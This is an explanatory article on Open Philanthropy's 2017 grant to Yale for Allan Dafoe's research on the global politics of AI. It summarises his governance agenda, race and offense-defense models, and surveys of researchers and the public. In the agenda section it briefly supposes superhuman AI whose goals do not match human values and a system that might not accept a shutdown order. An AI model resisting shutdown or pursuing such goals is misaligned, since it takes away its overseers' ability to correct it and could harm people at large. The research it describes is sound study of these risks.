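# Open Philanthropy's 2017 Grant to Yale for Allan Dafoe's Research on the Global Politics of AI

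## The 2017 grant: what it paid for and why it was made

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaking organisation, recommended two gifts totalling $299,320 to Yale University for research on the global politics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Allan Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, led the work. It concerned how states and companies would treat one another as AI grew more powerful, including whether they would race to build it and how it might affect the military balance.

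According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, the money would pay for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and other research expenses. It would also pay for Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance in connection with his work in Oxford, where he planned to do part of the research over the following year at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The page does not break the sum down by item or by gift.

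The funder was called the Open Philanthropy Project in 2017 and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. It started inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and finished separating from it during 2017, as its co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*. Its main source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so the gifts have a second public record, Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*, with an award date of July 2017.

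"Recommended" refers to one step in Open Philanthropy's grant process. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky explained that a staff member investigates and recommends a grant, which he and Tuna then approve, subject to a grant agreement and other checks. Months often passed between a recommendation and its announcement, so the decision about Yale may well have been made before July.

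The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in April 2024, was a small research institute at the University of Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the dangers of machines more capable than people. FHI had around 24 people at the end of 2016, including associates and support staff, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. Its researchers worked on AI safety, the technical problem of building systems that do what their makers intend. They also worked on what they called AI strategy, the question of what governments, companies and others should do as the technology advances. People soon began calling much of this second field AI governance.

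There was little research on AI strategy in 2017. Dafoe (2017) spoke that year in Boston at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He said he had heard AI researchers remark that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years earlier, when only a handful of people in the world worked on safety seriously and full time.

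### From great-power war to AI

Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in the 80,000 Hours careers organisation's podcast episode *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world…*, that he became interested in AI before he became interested in war. As an undergraduate he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found one graph compelling. It extended the growth of computing power into the future and showed where it would pass the capacity of a dragonfly, a human brain and all human brains together. Dafoe thought the biological comparison was hugely problematic and Kurzweil's forecast of the social effects too utopian, but he still thought the trend implied very powerful computers within a century.

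He looked for somewhere to study this. A doctoral programme in science and technology studies at Cornell sounded broad enough, but scholars there mostly asked how societies construct their technologies. Dafoe wrote a master's thesis on technological determinism. One of its cases was Japan, where the Tokugawa regime tried to keep the world out until foreign military and commercial pressure ended the attempt. He then moved to political science, intending to work on AI and labour, but got distracted by studying war between great powers.

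In his Boston talk, Dafoe pointed out that most wars are small, but most battle deaths come from the two world wars. The distribution of war sizes is close to a power law, and if one extends it, most of the expected harm lies in wars larger than any so far, which would kill a billion people or more. A researcher who studies the common wars therefore misses most of the problem. Dafoe applied the same reasoning to AI, where the worst outcomes also have no precedent and, in his view, a probability too large to round down to zero.

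For years Dafoe ended conversations about AI by telling friends that there was still time, because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. He planned to take up the subject once he had tenure. Then in 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Dafoe decided he could not wait. He contacted Bostrom and began working with FHI. A year later he was still an assistant professor without tenure.

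The work carried some professional risk. When Dafoe presented it at Yale, someone asked how he would be empirical about it, and he could only answer that data on the future are hard to get. He found that doctoral students took the topic seriously but that the discipline did not fully support work on the future. This may be one reason the project needed a private donor, though Open Philanthropy did not say so.

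### The research group and the year in Oxford

Dafoe already had a research group when Open Philanthropy made the grant. He and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, founded the Global Politics of AI Research Group in 2016. By the end of that year it had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, according to FHI. Dafoe was at Yale and was also a research associate at FHI. He taught a seminar on the global politics of AI, for which a student thanked him in *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018). Two full-time assistants were a significant addition to a group that relied heavily on volunteers.

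In the same review, FHI set out its plans for 2017 and said it was recruiting a leading specialist in international relations, with a strong interest in AI, from a top American university. It did not name the person, but the description fits Dafoe closely. If he was the recruit, FHI was arranging his move about half a year before the award date, and Open Philanthropy funded a plan already under way.

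By the third quarter of 2017, Dafoe had taken a year's sabbatical from Yale to work with the group at the Future of Humanity Institute. According to the institute's update for that quarter, he organised its strategy team with Flynn and produced written evidence for a House of Lords committee on AI with the researcher Miles Brundage. He also analysed openness in AI development and prospects for global cooperation, did some consulting, and worked on relations with the university. He was also writing a research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), whose title page dates the first draft to the same month as the grant. A fair part of this work was organising, though the stated purpose of the gifts was research. The two public records do not show which tasks the money paid for.

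Dafoe was still an assistant professor at Yale in 2017, although the Oxford Martin School's short biography, *Allan Dafoe*, puts his professorship there "before 2016". Open Philanthropy described him as a Yale assistant professor in its text on the July 2017 gifts, as did FHI that autumn. When Open Philanthropy supported the same work through Oxford in 2018, it noted that he had been at Yale when it provided the 2017 funds. Perhaps the biography has the wrong date because he turned to AI in 2016. He is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI, the research centre that grew out of his group.

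### Reconstructing the reasons

Open Philanthropy gave almost no reasons for the gifts on the grant page, beyond placing them within its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. The rest of this section is therefore a reconstruction of its reasoning from what its staff wrote or said about related decisions.

The earliest evidence is Karnofsky's post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 6 May 2016, fourteen months before the award. In it, he argued for treating AI risk as a major priority. His argument depended on transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He saw at least a 10% chance of it arriving within twenty years. Most of the post concerns technical research, but he also wanted more institutions with policy expertise to think through scenarios for transformative AI and how governments,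 companies and individual researchers should react in each.

He saw two obstacles. There were few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that staff could investigate and recommend without much work. And paying people to think about misuse of AI could backfire, because they would have an incentive to draw attention to their subject, and that attention could lead to premature regulation. But he thought AI risk had already attracted enough publicity to make bad regulation a real danger, and that credible analysts might improve matters, even if they only argued against regulating for the time being.

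Dafoe seems a decent answer to both. He had a group, a host institute and a research programme, so there was something to fund. He was also a university social scientist with a record in another field, which presumably made him less likely to cause alarm than a campaigner. The fit is imperfect, since Karnofsky had asked for institutions and Dafoe was one scholar without tenure. But Karnofsky also wrote that philanthropists who build fields must sometimes back people for their leadership and mission, before there is any immediate plan for impact.

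In March 2017, four months before the award date, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for a much larger grant to FHI. Nick Beckstead, who had been a research fellow at FHI according to the EA Forum's biography of him, investigated that grant and later the 2018 gift for Dafoe's work in Oxford. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus on strategic questions about AI risk and a comparable record. But it also complained that FHI's junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior figure, that too much of the institute's impact depended on Bostrom, and that it had relatively little experience of policy analysis. A political scientist who would come to Oxford and run a strategy team could help with all of these. This connection is only an inference, since nobody at Open Philanthropy drew it in public, but it would explain why a funder that had just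 given FHI general support would pay separately to bring one more person there.

The evidence closest in time to the grant is *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a talk by Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of AI risk. He spoke about a year after Karnofsky's post and referred to the autumn as still to come, which places the talk within a few months of the Yale award. Dewey said Open Philanthropy was not really sure how to build the field of AI strategy, and he could see no academic discipline whose members already had the right mix of skills. (He was much more confident about technical safety, because machine learning departments already contained the people he needed.) So his team was talking to governments, think tanks and companies, supporting FHI, and making "a few experimental grants to people in academia and elsewhere" to find out who would be productive.

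Dewey did not name Yale, but his description fits a modest grant to a single professor well. He also thought people should do this work full time rather than casually alongside something else. The gifts funded that kind of work by paying for a year in Oxford for Dafoe and two full-time assistants.

The grant reflected a general policy that Open Philanthropy had described in an essay called "Hits-Based Giving", published on 4 April 2016, a month before Karnofsky's post. Under this policy, a funder accepts that many grants will achieve nothing, provided that a few succeed on a large enough scale to make up for the rest. It can therefore back an untested field.

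### Sign uncertainty

In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser explained a weakness of hits-based giving in AI governance: a funder often does not know whether achieving a goal would help or harm. He called this sign uncertainty. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress in AI might make politics more cooperative by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to prepare. Muehlhauser wrote this three years after the Yale decision, so his account may include things that staff learned in between.

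He gave a worked example in a footnote. Take a grant of $1 million with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now keep the 40% chance of success, but suppose that a third of the failures do damage, so that there is a 20% chance of losing 100 units and a 40% chance of no effect:

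0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units.

A unit of expected benefit now costs $50,000. Both grants have a 40% chance of helping, but the second also has a 20% chance of doing harm, which halves its expected benefit. If the chance of harm were 30%, a unit would cost $100,000. At 40%, the expected benefit would be zero, so the grant wouldn't be worth making at any price.

This favours research into which goals are worth pursuing. If a study could reveal in advance whether the second grant in the example would do damage, the funder would keep its $1 million in the fifth of cases where it would, and spend it in the others. The average outlay would be $800,000 for an expected benefit of 40 units, or $20,000 a unit before the cost of the study. A study that cost as much as the Yale gifts would raise this to about $27,500 a unit, compared with $50,000 without a study. Real research is far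 less reliable, and the people in charge may ignore it, but one good answer about regulation or racing could inform many grants.

Such research can also do harm, as Karnofsky recognised when he worried about premature regulation. His worry was a form of sign uncertainty. Muehlhauser's arithmetic is from 2020, but Karnofsky published the concern behind it in 2016, before the Yale decision, so it is reasonable to think that it played some part in that decision. Muehlhauser listed the kinds of work that Open Philanthropy favoured because of this uncertainty. The first was research on which goals would help, and his example was Open Philanthropy's funding of GovAI.

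### The size of the grant

Muehlhauser also estimated how much of each grant supported work on AI governance, though he called the figures guesses. He put the Yale gifts above 90%, and they are among the first four entries in his list with that label. His estimates are still useful for comparing the Yale gifts with two other 2017 grants, the one to FHI and one to the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes the UCLA grant.

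| Recipient | Amount | Date | Main use | Share for AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | $1,995,425 | March 2017 (announced) | Reserves and new staff | Under 35% |
| UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | May 2017 (awarded) | Two fellows for three years, research, meetings | Over 90% |
| Yale University | $299,320 | July 2017 (awarded) | Two research assistants, Dafoe's costs in Oxford | Over 90% |

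FHI received nearly seven times as much as Yale, and UCLA about five times as much. The gap narrows when the comparison is limited to governance work or annual funding. Muehlhauser guessed that less than $700,000 of the FHI money went to governance, and FHI planned to put £1 million, well over half the total, into its reserves. UCLA's grant works out to roughly $512,000 a year. If the Yale gifts covered about one year, they provided more than half that much annually.

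By Karnofsky's count, Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million in grants for AI risk in 2017, and Yale's share was under 1%. OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, received $30 million, and another $6.5 million went to three grants for technical safety research.

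## The research agenda drafted in the month of the grant

Dafoe first drafted *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He cites many works from 2018 in the published text, including a measurement that OpenAI published that May, so it can't be the July draft unchanged. He spoke on the subject at Stanford in January 2018, and in the abstract of that talk, *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), he lists almost the same dangers as in the agenda, in almost the same words. In an interview published in May 2018, he told Wiblin and Harris that he was still working on the agenda. Some of the thinking therefore came before the Yale money could have paid for much, but much of the revision took place in the year that the gifts were meant to support.

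Dafoe issued the agenda from Oxford. Its title page names GovAI and FHI but not Yale, although his slides for a workshop on machine learning and security list both Yale and FHI as his affiliations. In a footnote, Dafoe thanks about forty people, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Dewey of Open Philanthropy and Helen Toner, who worked there in 2017. He also credits Dewey with the wording of one of the main risks. Open Philanthropy's staff evidently discussed the work with him, but the agenda has no funding statement, and his thanks for their comments don't show who paid for it.

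### The problem and the four risks

Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as devising the global norms, policies and institutions most likely to make the development and use of advanced AI beneficial. AI safety deals with how engineers build the systems, while governance deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them. For example, how to make a system accept a shutdown order is a safety question, while whether a company would give that order with a rival close behind is a governance question.

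He asked readers to imagine that, in a year's time, a leading AI lab sees profound progress ahead. With a big push, it would probably develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in some strategic field, such as hacking, persuasion, military intelligence or AI research itself. Nobody would know which ability would come first, how hard it would be to make the system safe, or which plans for using it would benefit the world. He wanted researchers to prepare for this situation.

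Dafoe then named four sources of catastrophe. One is robust totalitarianism, in which lie detection, constant surveillance and autonomous weapons let rulers hold power without much support. Another is war between great powers, perhaps nuclear, because AI might give an advantage to whoever strikes first or speed up a crisis until people could no longer manage it. A third is that developers might build broadly superhuman systems whose goals don't match human values, which could lead to human extinction.

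The fourth is value erosion. Even without an acute disaster, competitors may keep giving up things they care about to stay competitive. Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours that when one group gains an advantage, the others must follow it or lose their resources to it. His 2022 handbook chapter includes one example from Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress. According to Dafoe, Zuckerberg planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies.

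Dafoe treated all four risks as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A lab that takes a chance with a dangerous system would get most of the gain if it succeeded, but the whole world, including later generations, would share the loss if it failed. Labs and individual governments therefore have too little reason to be careful. The usual remedy is an institution that makes those responsible pay for the harm, but no authority can impose one on the great powers.

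Dafoe said that the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. That seems too strong for misaligned AI. By his own account, experts disagree widely about how hard safety is, and if nobody can work out how to make such a system safe, institutions can only stop people from building it.

### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe sorted the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the conflicting interests of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan.

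In the technical cluster, he began with whether progress will be sudden and broad. If most powerful abilities arrive at once, there is little point in studying the order in which they will come. He illustrated one route to a sudden jump with a function in which progress depends on the scarcest of three inputs:

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose X is a missing algorithm, and Y and Z are computing power and data that have been piling up unused. While X is at 0, progress is 0, even if Y and Z are already at 1. When X rises to 1, progress goes from 0 to 1 in a single step. Copying the system could add to the jump. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that reused its training hardware might go from one generally intelligent system to ten million, Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris.

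The same cluster includes the cost of safety. Dafoe described an easy case, in which preventing catastrophe adds 1–10% to the cost of developing a system, a medium case of 10–100%, and a hard case above 100%. In the medium case, a lot depends on incentives. Companies may learn caution from a few accidents and the lawsuits that follow, but only if the first accidents are ones the world can recover from.

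AI politics covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. On domestic politics, Dafoe asked whether AI would make authoritarian governments more durable. Dictators have needed officers and soldiers willing to carry out repression, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. He also asked when the public would start to matter. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Eisenhower administration tried and failed to persuade Americans that the satellite was insignificant, and within months public alarm had redirected American technology policy. On the economy, his main questions were whether a few firms would capture most of the value from AI and whether governments would respond by protecting national champions.

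Ideal governance concerns what people would build if they could cooperate. It includes questions about which values different societies share and which institutions could provide security against dangerous AI without sliding into tyranny. Dafoe thought there was reason to start early, because people may agree to share the wealth from AI while nobody knows who will get rich, and the eventual winners will have less incentive to share it. He admitted that this was the least developed cluster. It takes up four of the 53 pages, compared with nineteen for the technical landscape, which is a little surprising in a political scientist's agenda.

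### Government control of AI

The part on international security starts with problems already visible in 2018, such as autonomous weapons, cyber operations and political influence campaigns. Dafoe regarded many of them as milder versions of later problems, so solutions to them might be useful again.

He then turned to government control. Researchers still published most basic AI research openly because it earned them recognition. Dafoe thought this could change if governments came to see AI as a military or economic asset, or as catastrophically dangerous. They might then securitise it, treating it as a matter of national security. He asked how likely this was, whether it would happen before AI became transformative, which legal tools a state could use, and how companies would respond.

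On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used one such tool, export controls, to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Dafoe had asked about legal tools in general and did not predict this use of them. His questions were also mostly about research and development, whereas the order concerned finished models.

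### Why a race would reduce spending on safety

Dafoe used the term "technology race" for a contest in which being ahead of others brings large gains. He worried that competitors in such a race would put less into safety.

Two equally good labs compete for a prize worth 100, each with a 50% chance of winning, so each can expect 50. Either lab can save time by skipping a safety programme. If only one lab skips it, that lab's chance rises to 70%, but it also takes on a risk of accidents, with an average loss of 10 to itself. It can expect 70 − 10 = 60, which is better than 50, so it skips the programme. The other lab is left with a 30% chance and can expect 30. If it skips the programme too, its chance returns to 50% and it can expect 50 − 10 = 40, which is better than 30.

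Both labs end up with 40 instead of 50. Neither has gained a lead over the other, and neither has a safety programme. This happens even though each lab counts all the harm an accident would do to itself. If an accident also did enormous damage to everyone else, the labs would make the same choices, because they don't count that damage.

The argument applies only to safety that doesn't help a lab win. Car buyers will pay extra for some safety features, so competition encourages carmakers to offer them. But a customer has little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers, which is the kind that matters most for catastrophic risks.

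A lab that is two years ahead gains almost nothing by saving a few months, so it has time to be careful. This suggests that close races are the most dangerous. If they are, the leader should arguably stop its technology from spreading, even though this would make science less open. Dafoe called the premise about close races plausible and asked whether it holds in general. He also pointed to a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. It would be rash to restrict research before settling whether close races are in fact the most dangerous.

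A mistaken belief can start a race, since a country that thinks its rival is racing has a reason to race too. Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris the example of Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin seems to have made it off the cuff while giving schoolchildren feedback on their science projects, but the media and serious national security thinkers seized on it. Dafoe therefore wanted people to be careful about describing AI development as an arms race.

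### Avoiding or ending a race

Dafoe listed norms, informal agreements, treaties and institutions as ways out of a race, and suggested six conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Both sides see a strong interest in a deal.
- They already trust each other.
- They agree on what compliance means.
- They can check compliance quickly and in public.
- Neither would suffer much if the other cheated.
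- Neither has much to gain from cheating.

He thought AI looked worse than other technologies on the last four. It might do better on the first, if governments came to see racing as a threat to everyone's existence. On trust, he noted that China and the West got on fairly well compared with the parties to earlier arms races.

Third parties could help check compliance, and Dafoe described four kinds of organisation, from weakest to strongest. The weakest would only set safety standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance. He considered this feasible and almost certainly worth doing. A stronger body, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also verify compliance and rule on breaches, and states could then impose sanctions. A third kind would enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control the technology, like the Atomic Development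 Authority that American officials proposed in 1946. He doubted that great powers would readily give up so much control, and asked what might persuade them.

Dangerous uses of AI are also harder to separate from harmless ones than dangerous uses of nuclear material are. The planners of 1946 could identify steps in the nuclear cycle that a country had no good reason to take unless it was considering a bomb. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that an AI system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one.

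Illinois has since adopted outside verification on a much smaller scale. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Here too, Dafoe had raised a question without forecasting the answer, and he was asking about rival states. Checking whether a company meets its obligations under the Illinois law would do little to reassure the Chinese government about American military AI.

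### The objection about present harms

Some critics think that attention to extreme risks comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2016, a year before Dafoe's first draft, that the alarm about superintelligence was a distraction from discrimination by existing software. One of her examples was a Google photo app that had labelled black people as gorillas. Dafoe uses the same incident, which Google handled by removing the gorilla label, to show that quick patches don't make AI safe in general.

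His preface contains a partial reply. He wrote that focusing on extreme risks doesn't necessarily imply that they are likely or the most important. He was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. He also gave reasons for discussing risks more than opportunities, including that markets are less likely to deal with risks. This explains his choice of subject, but he doesn't argue that others should adopt his readers' priorities.

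Dafoe gave a better answer in his conversation with Wiblin and Harris. He said that even if AI research had stopped in 2017, wider use of the existing technology could have led to mass unemployment, universal surveillance and the exposure of nuclear submarines. The agenda has sections on surveillance and inequality, which are present as well as future concerns, but none on algorithmic discrimination, so Crawford's complaint is still partly justified.

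Dafoe returned to the dispute in 2022, writing that it was unhelpful, and often wrong, to set AI ethics against work on existential risk, because the research and policies they need overlap considerably. He recommended "scalable governance", meaning solutions to today's problems that will also help with extreme ones. This is reasonable, but the two camps would still have to compete for money and attention where their work doesn't overlap.

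### Use of the agenda and the handbook chapter

Dafoe meant the agenda as a way into the field for new researchers, and in it he directs them to a syllabus on AI and international security by his colleague Remco Zwetsloot. On 18 October 2018, seven weeks after publication, Dafoe gave a talk with the same title at the international relations colloquium of Oxford's politics department. The Future of Humanity Institute listed the agenda as his new paper on the page for a podcast episode about AI policy.

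Dafoe revised the framework in "AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses", the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. Kristian Repo reformatted the chapter for the autumn 2025 cohort of a course called FAIS Governance.

The chapter defines AI governance descriptively as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and normatively as the hope that these lead to good decisions. Dafoe had drawn this distinction in his 2019 slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, where he described good governance as effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive, and he added "safe" to that list in the chapter.

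Dafoe kept four groups of risks but widened two of them. He put totalitarianism in a group with inequality and social turbulence. He grouped the control of AI with the older problem of controlling armies, corporations and political parties, which societies have only partly solved. He also proposed looking at AI in three ways: as a general purpose technology like electricity, as an information technology like the printing press, and as an intelligence technology, a category that for him included bureaucracies and markets.

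The agenda now discussed algorithmic bias in more depth. Dafoe described an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software for predicting whether defendants will reoffend wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Researchers later showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can treat them equally on all three common measures: false positives, false negatives and calibration (whether a given risk score means the same for each group). Society therefore has to decide which kind of fairness it wants, and Dafoe thought the lack of agreement on this was one reason the problem is so hard to govern.

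He also estimated the danger of a race by modeling it as a war of attrition, in which two sides keep raising the risk until one gives up. In a simple version, each side values the prize at a random amount between 0 and 1, so the average value is 1/2. Auction theory implies that the two sides' combined losses from this risk will equal, on average, the lower of their two values, which averages 1/3. Each side therefore loses an average of 1/6, a third of the prize's average value.

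If a leader thinks victory would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it, accepting an expected loss worth a third of the prize means accepting a 33% chance of nuclear war. That figure is an average, so a leader who wanted the prize unusually badly would accept a higher risk. Dafoe thought real leaders might do worse than those in the model, since they may be overconfident, care about honour, or believe their own side is being careful while the other is reckless.

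The chapter is more pessimistic than the agenda about relations with China. In 2018 Dafoe listed fairly good relations between China and the West as a factor favouring an agreement. In the chapter, which he wrote in May 2022, he described the two separating their supply chains, trade and research. He ended by suggesting that, in the long run, increasingly powerful technology and competition between great powers may not be compatible with human flourishing.

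## The group's other studies and their link to the grant

Dafoe and his colleagues wrote a lot between 2016 and early 2019, but it is hard to tie any one publication to the Yale gifts. Three of their main studies carry funding acknowledgements, but none of the three mentions the gifts. For the other publications, any link has to be inferred from dates, authors and affiliations.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

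The best-known of these studies, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), predates the grant. It reports a survey of machine learning researchers on when AI would overtake people and what would follow. Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student at Yale, were two of the five authors. The team collected the answers between 3 May and 28 June 2016, more than a year before the Yale award, and released the paper in May 2017, two months before the award. They thanked Open Philanthropy for its support, along with FHI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, but Open Philanthropy's support almost certainly came from other funding.

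The team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation didn't mention the subject, which made people with strong views less likely to be overrepresented. Those who replied had spent less time in the field than a random sample of those who didn't (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations. This probably had little effect on the results, because neither seniority nor citations predicted people's forecasts.

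The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some respondents named the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average forecast was a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061.

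Quoting only the 45-year figure makes the researchers sound much more settled than they were, because their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question and varied with where they had studied. The team asked some respondents instead when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so this is nearly the same question, but the 50% point moved from 45 years to 122. Respondents also tended to give earlier dates when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America.

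Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answers were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Dafoe later used the last figure to argue for more research, citing it as "at least a one-in-twenty chance" in his summary for a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

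The 2016 survey included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% of the researchers who responded thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only about 8% thought that working on the problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in the field.

Forecasts have shortened a great deal since. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and a new set of co-authors, reports a 2023 repeat of the survey in which the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a much faster scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Although this is one group's scenario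 and not a survey, the 2016 dates are now mainly of historical interest.

### *Policy Desiderata*

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had a working paper called *Policy Desiderata* by December 2016, seven months before the award. It later became a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on the ethics of AI, which Dafoe dates to 2019 in his list of publications.

The paper is about machines far more capable than people. Its three authors asked how a world with such machines would differ from the one policymakers are used to, and which considerations should therefore get more weight than usual. For example, someone who gives little weight to sharing wealth today might give it more if AI made the world so rich that a generous share for everyone cost almost nothing. The authors didn't try to settle what a good society looks like.

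### When more investment favours attack, and when it favours defence

Dafoe wrote his main theoretical paper of the period, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe 2019), with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI. They studied what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more. The question matters for AI because much of AI's military effect may come from quantity, such as more drones in the air and more software flaws found.

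Their clearest case involves zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. If both search at random, the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is, on average,

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

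The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
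| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides raise their effort from 1 to 5, the attacker ends up with nearly three times as many usable flaws. At low effort, the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws. From 5 onwards, they find more and more of the same ones, which are useless to the attacker, so further increases in effort by both sides help the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasion. Suppose a front has ten points, each army can usefully place at most one unit of troops at each point, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker puts all of it at one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two units each, 1.2 units get through. With five units each, the defender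 has half a unit at every point, and no attackers get through.

The pattern holds only if the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a warship could do this against missiles, because its own interceptors would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. If each side fires ten, two missiles hit on average, and if each side fires a hundred, twenty hit. In this case, further growth on both sides always favours the attacker. They thought drones might behave differently, since defensive drones can hover and coordinate, but they weren't sure.

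On this model, AI tools that search for software flaws would help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that the attackers' early advantage might be smaller if both sides use similar tools, because they will then tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. The defenders' later advantage is less certain than the table suggests, because the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it.

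The link to the Yale gifts is weak. Both authors gave Oxford as their affiliation and acknowledged only one funder, the European Research Council. GovAI already listed the paper as a manuscript in its report on 2018, so Dafoe may have worked on it during the year the gifts were meant to support. If so, the gifts may have paid for some of his time.

### American attitudes to AI

The next study is more closely connected to the source of the Yale money. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted by the polling company YouGov between 6 and 14 June 2018. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people, chose 2,000 who matched the population on gender, age, race and education, and weighted their answers. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to search the data for striking results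 afterwards.

More respondents supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%), with 28% neutral. Support was 59% among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33% among those with less than $30,000. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that groups whose jobs are easier to automate may like the technology less. 82% of respondents agreed that AI or robots need careful management, close to the 88% average in an earlier survey of the European Union.

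Respondents considered all thirteen governance problems on the survey's list important. They gave the highest ratings to surveillance, fake content online, cyber attacks and data privacy, which are much closer to everyday life than the dangers in Dafoe's research agenda. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) to develop AI in the public interest, while Facebook ranked last.

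One experiment by Zhang and Dafoe relates directly to Dafoe's worry about AI races. Respondents who were told about the risks of an AI arms race with China became slightly less supportive of US investment in military AI. Neither a nationalist message nor a warning that AI could threaten humanity changed people's preferences. The results suggest that explaining what a race would involve may do more to reduce support for military AI investment than warning about a threat to humanity.

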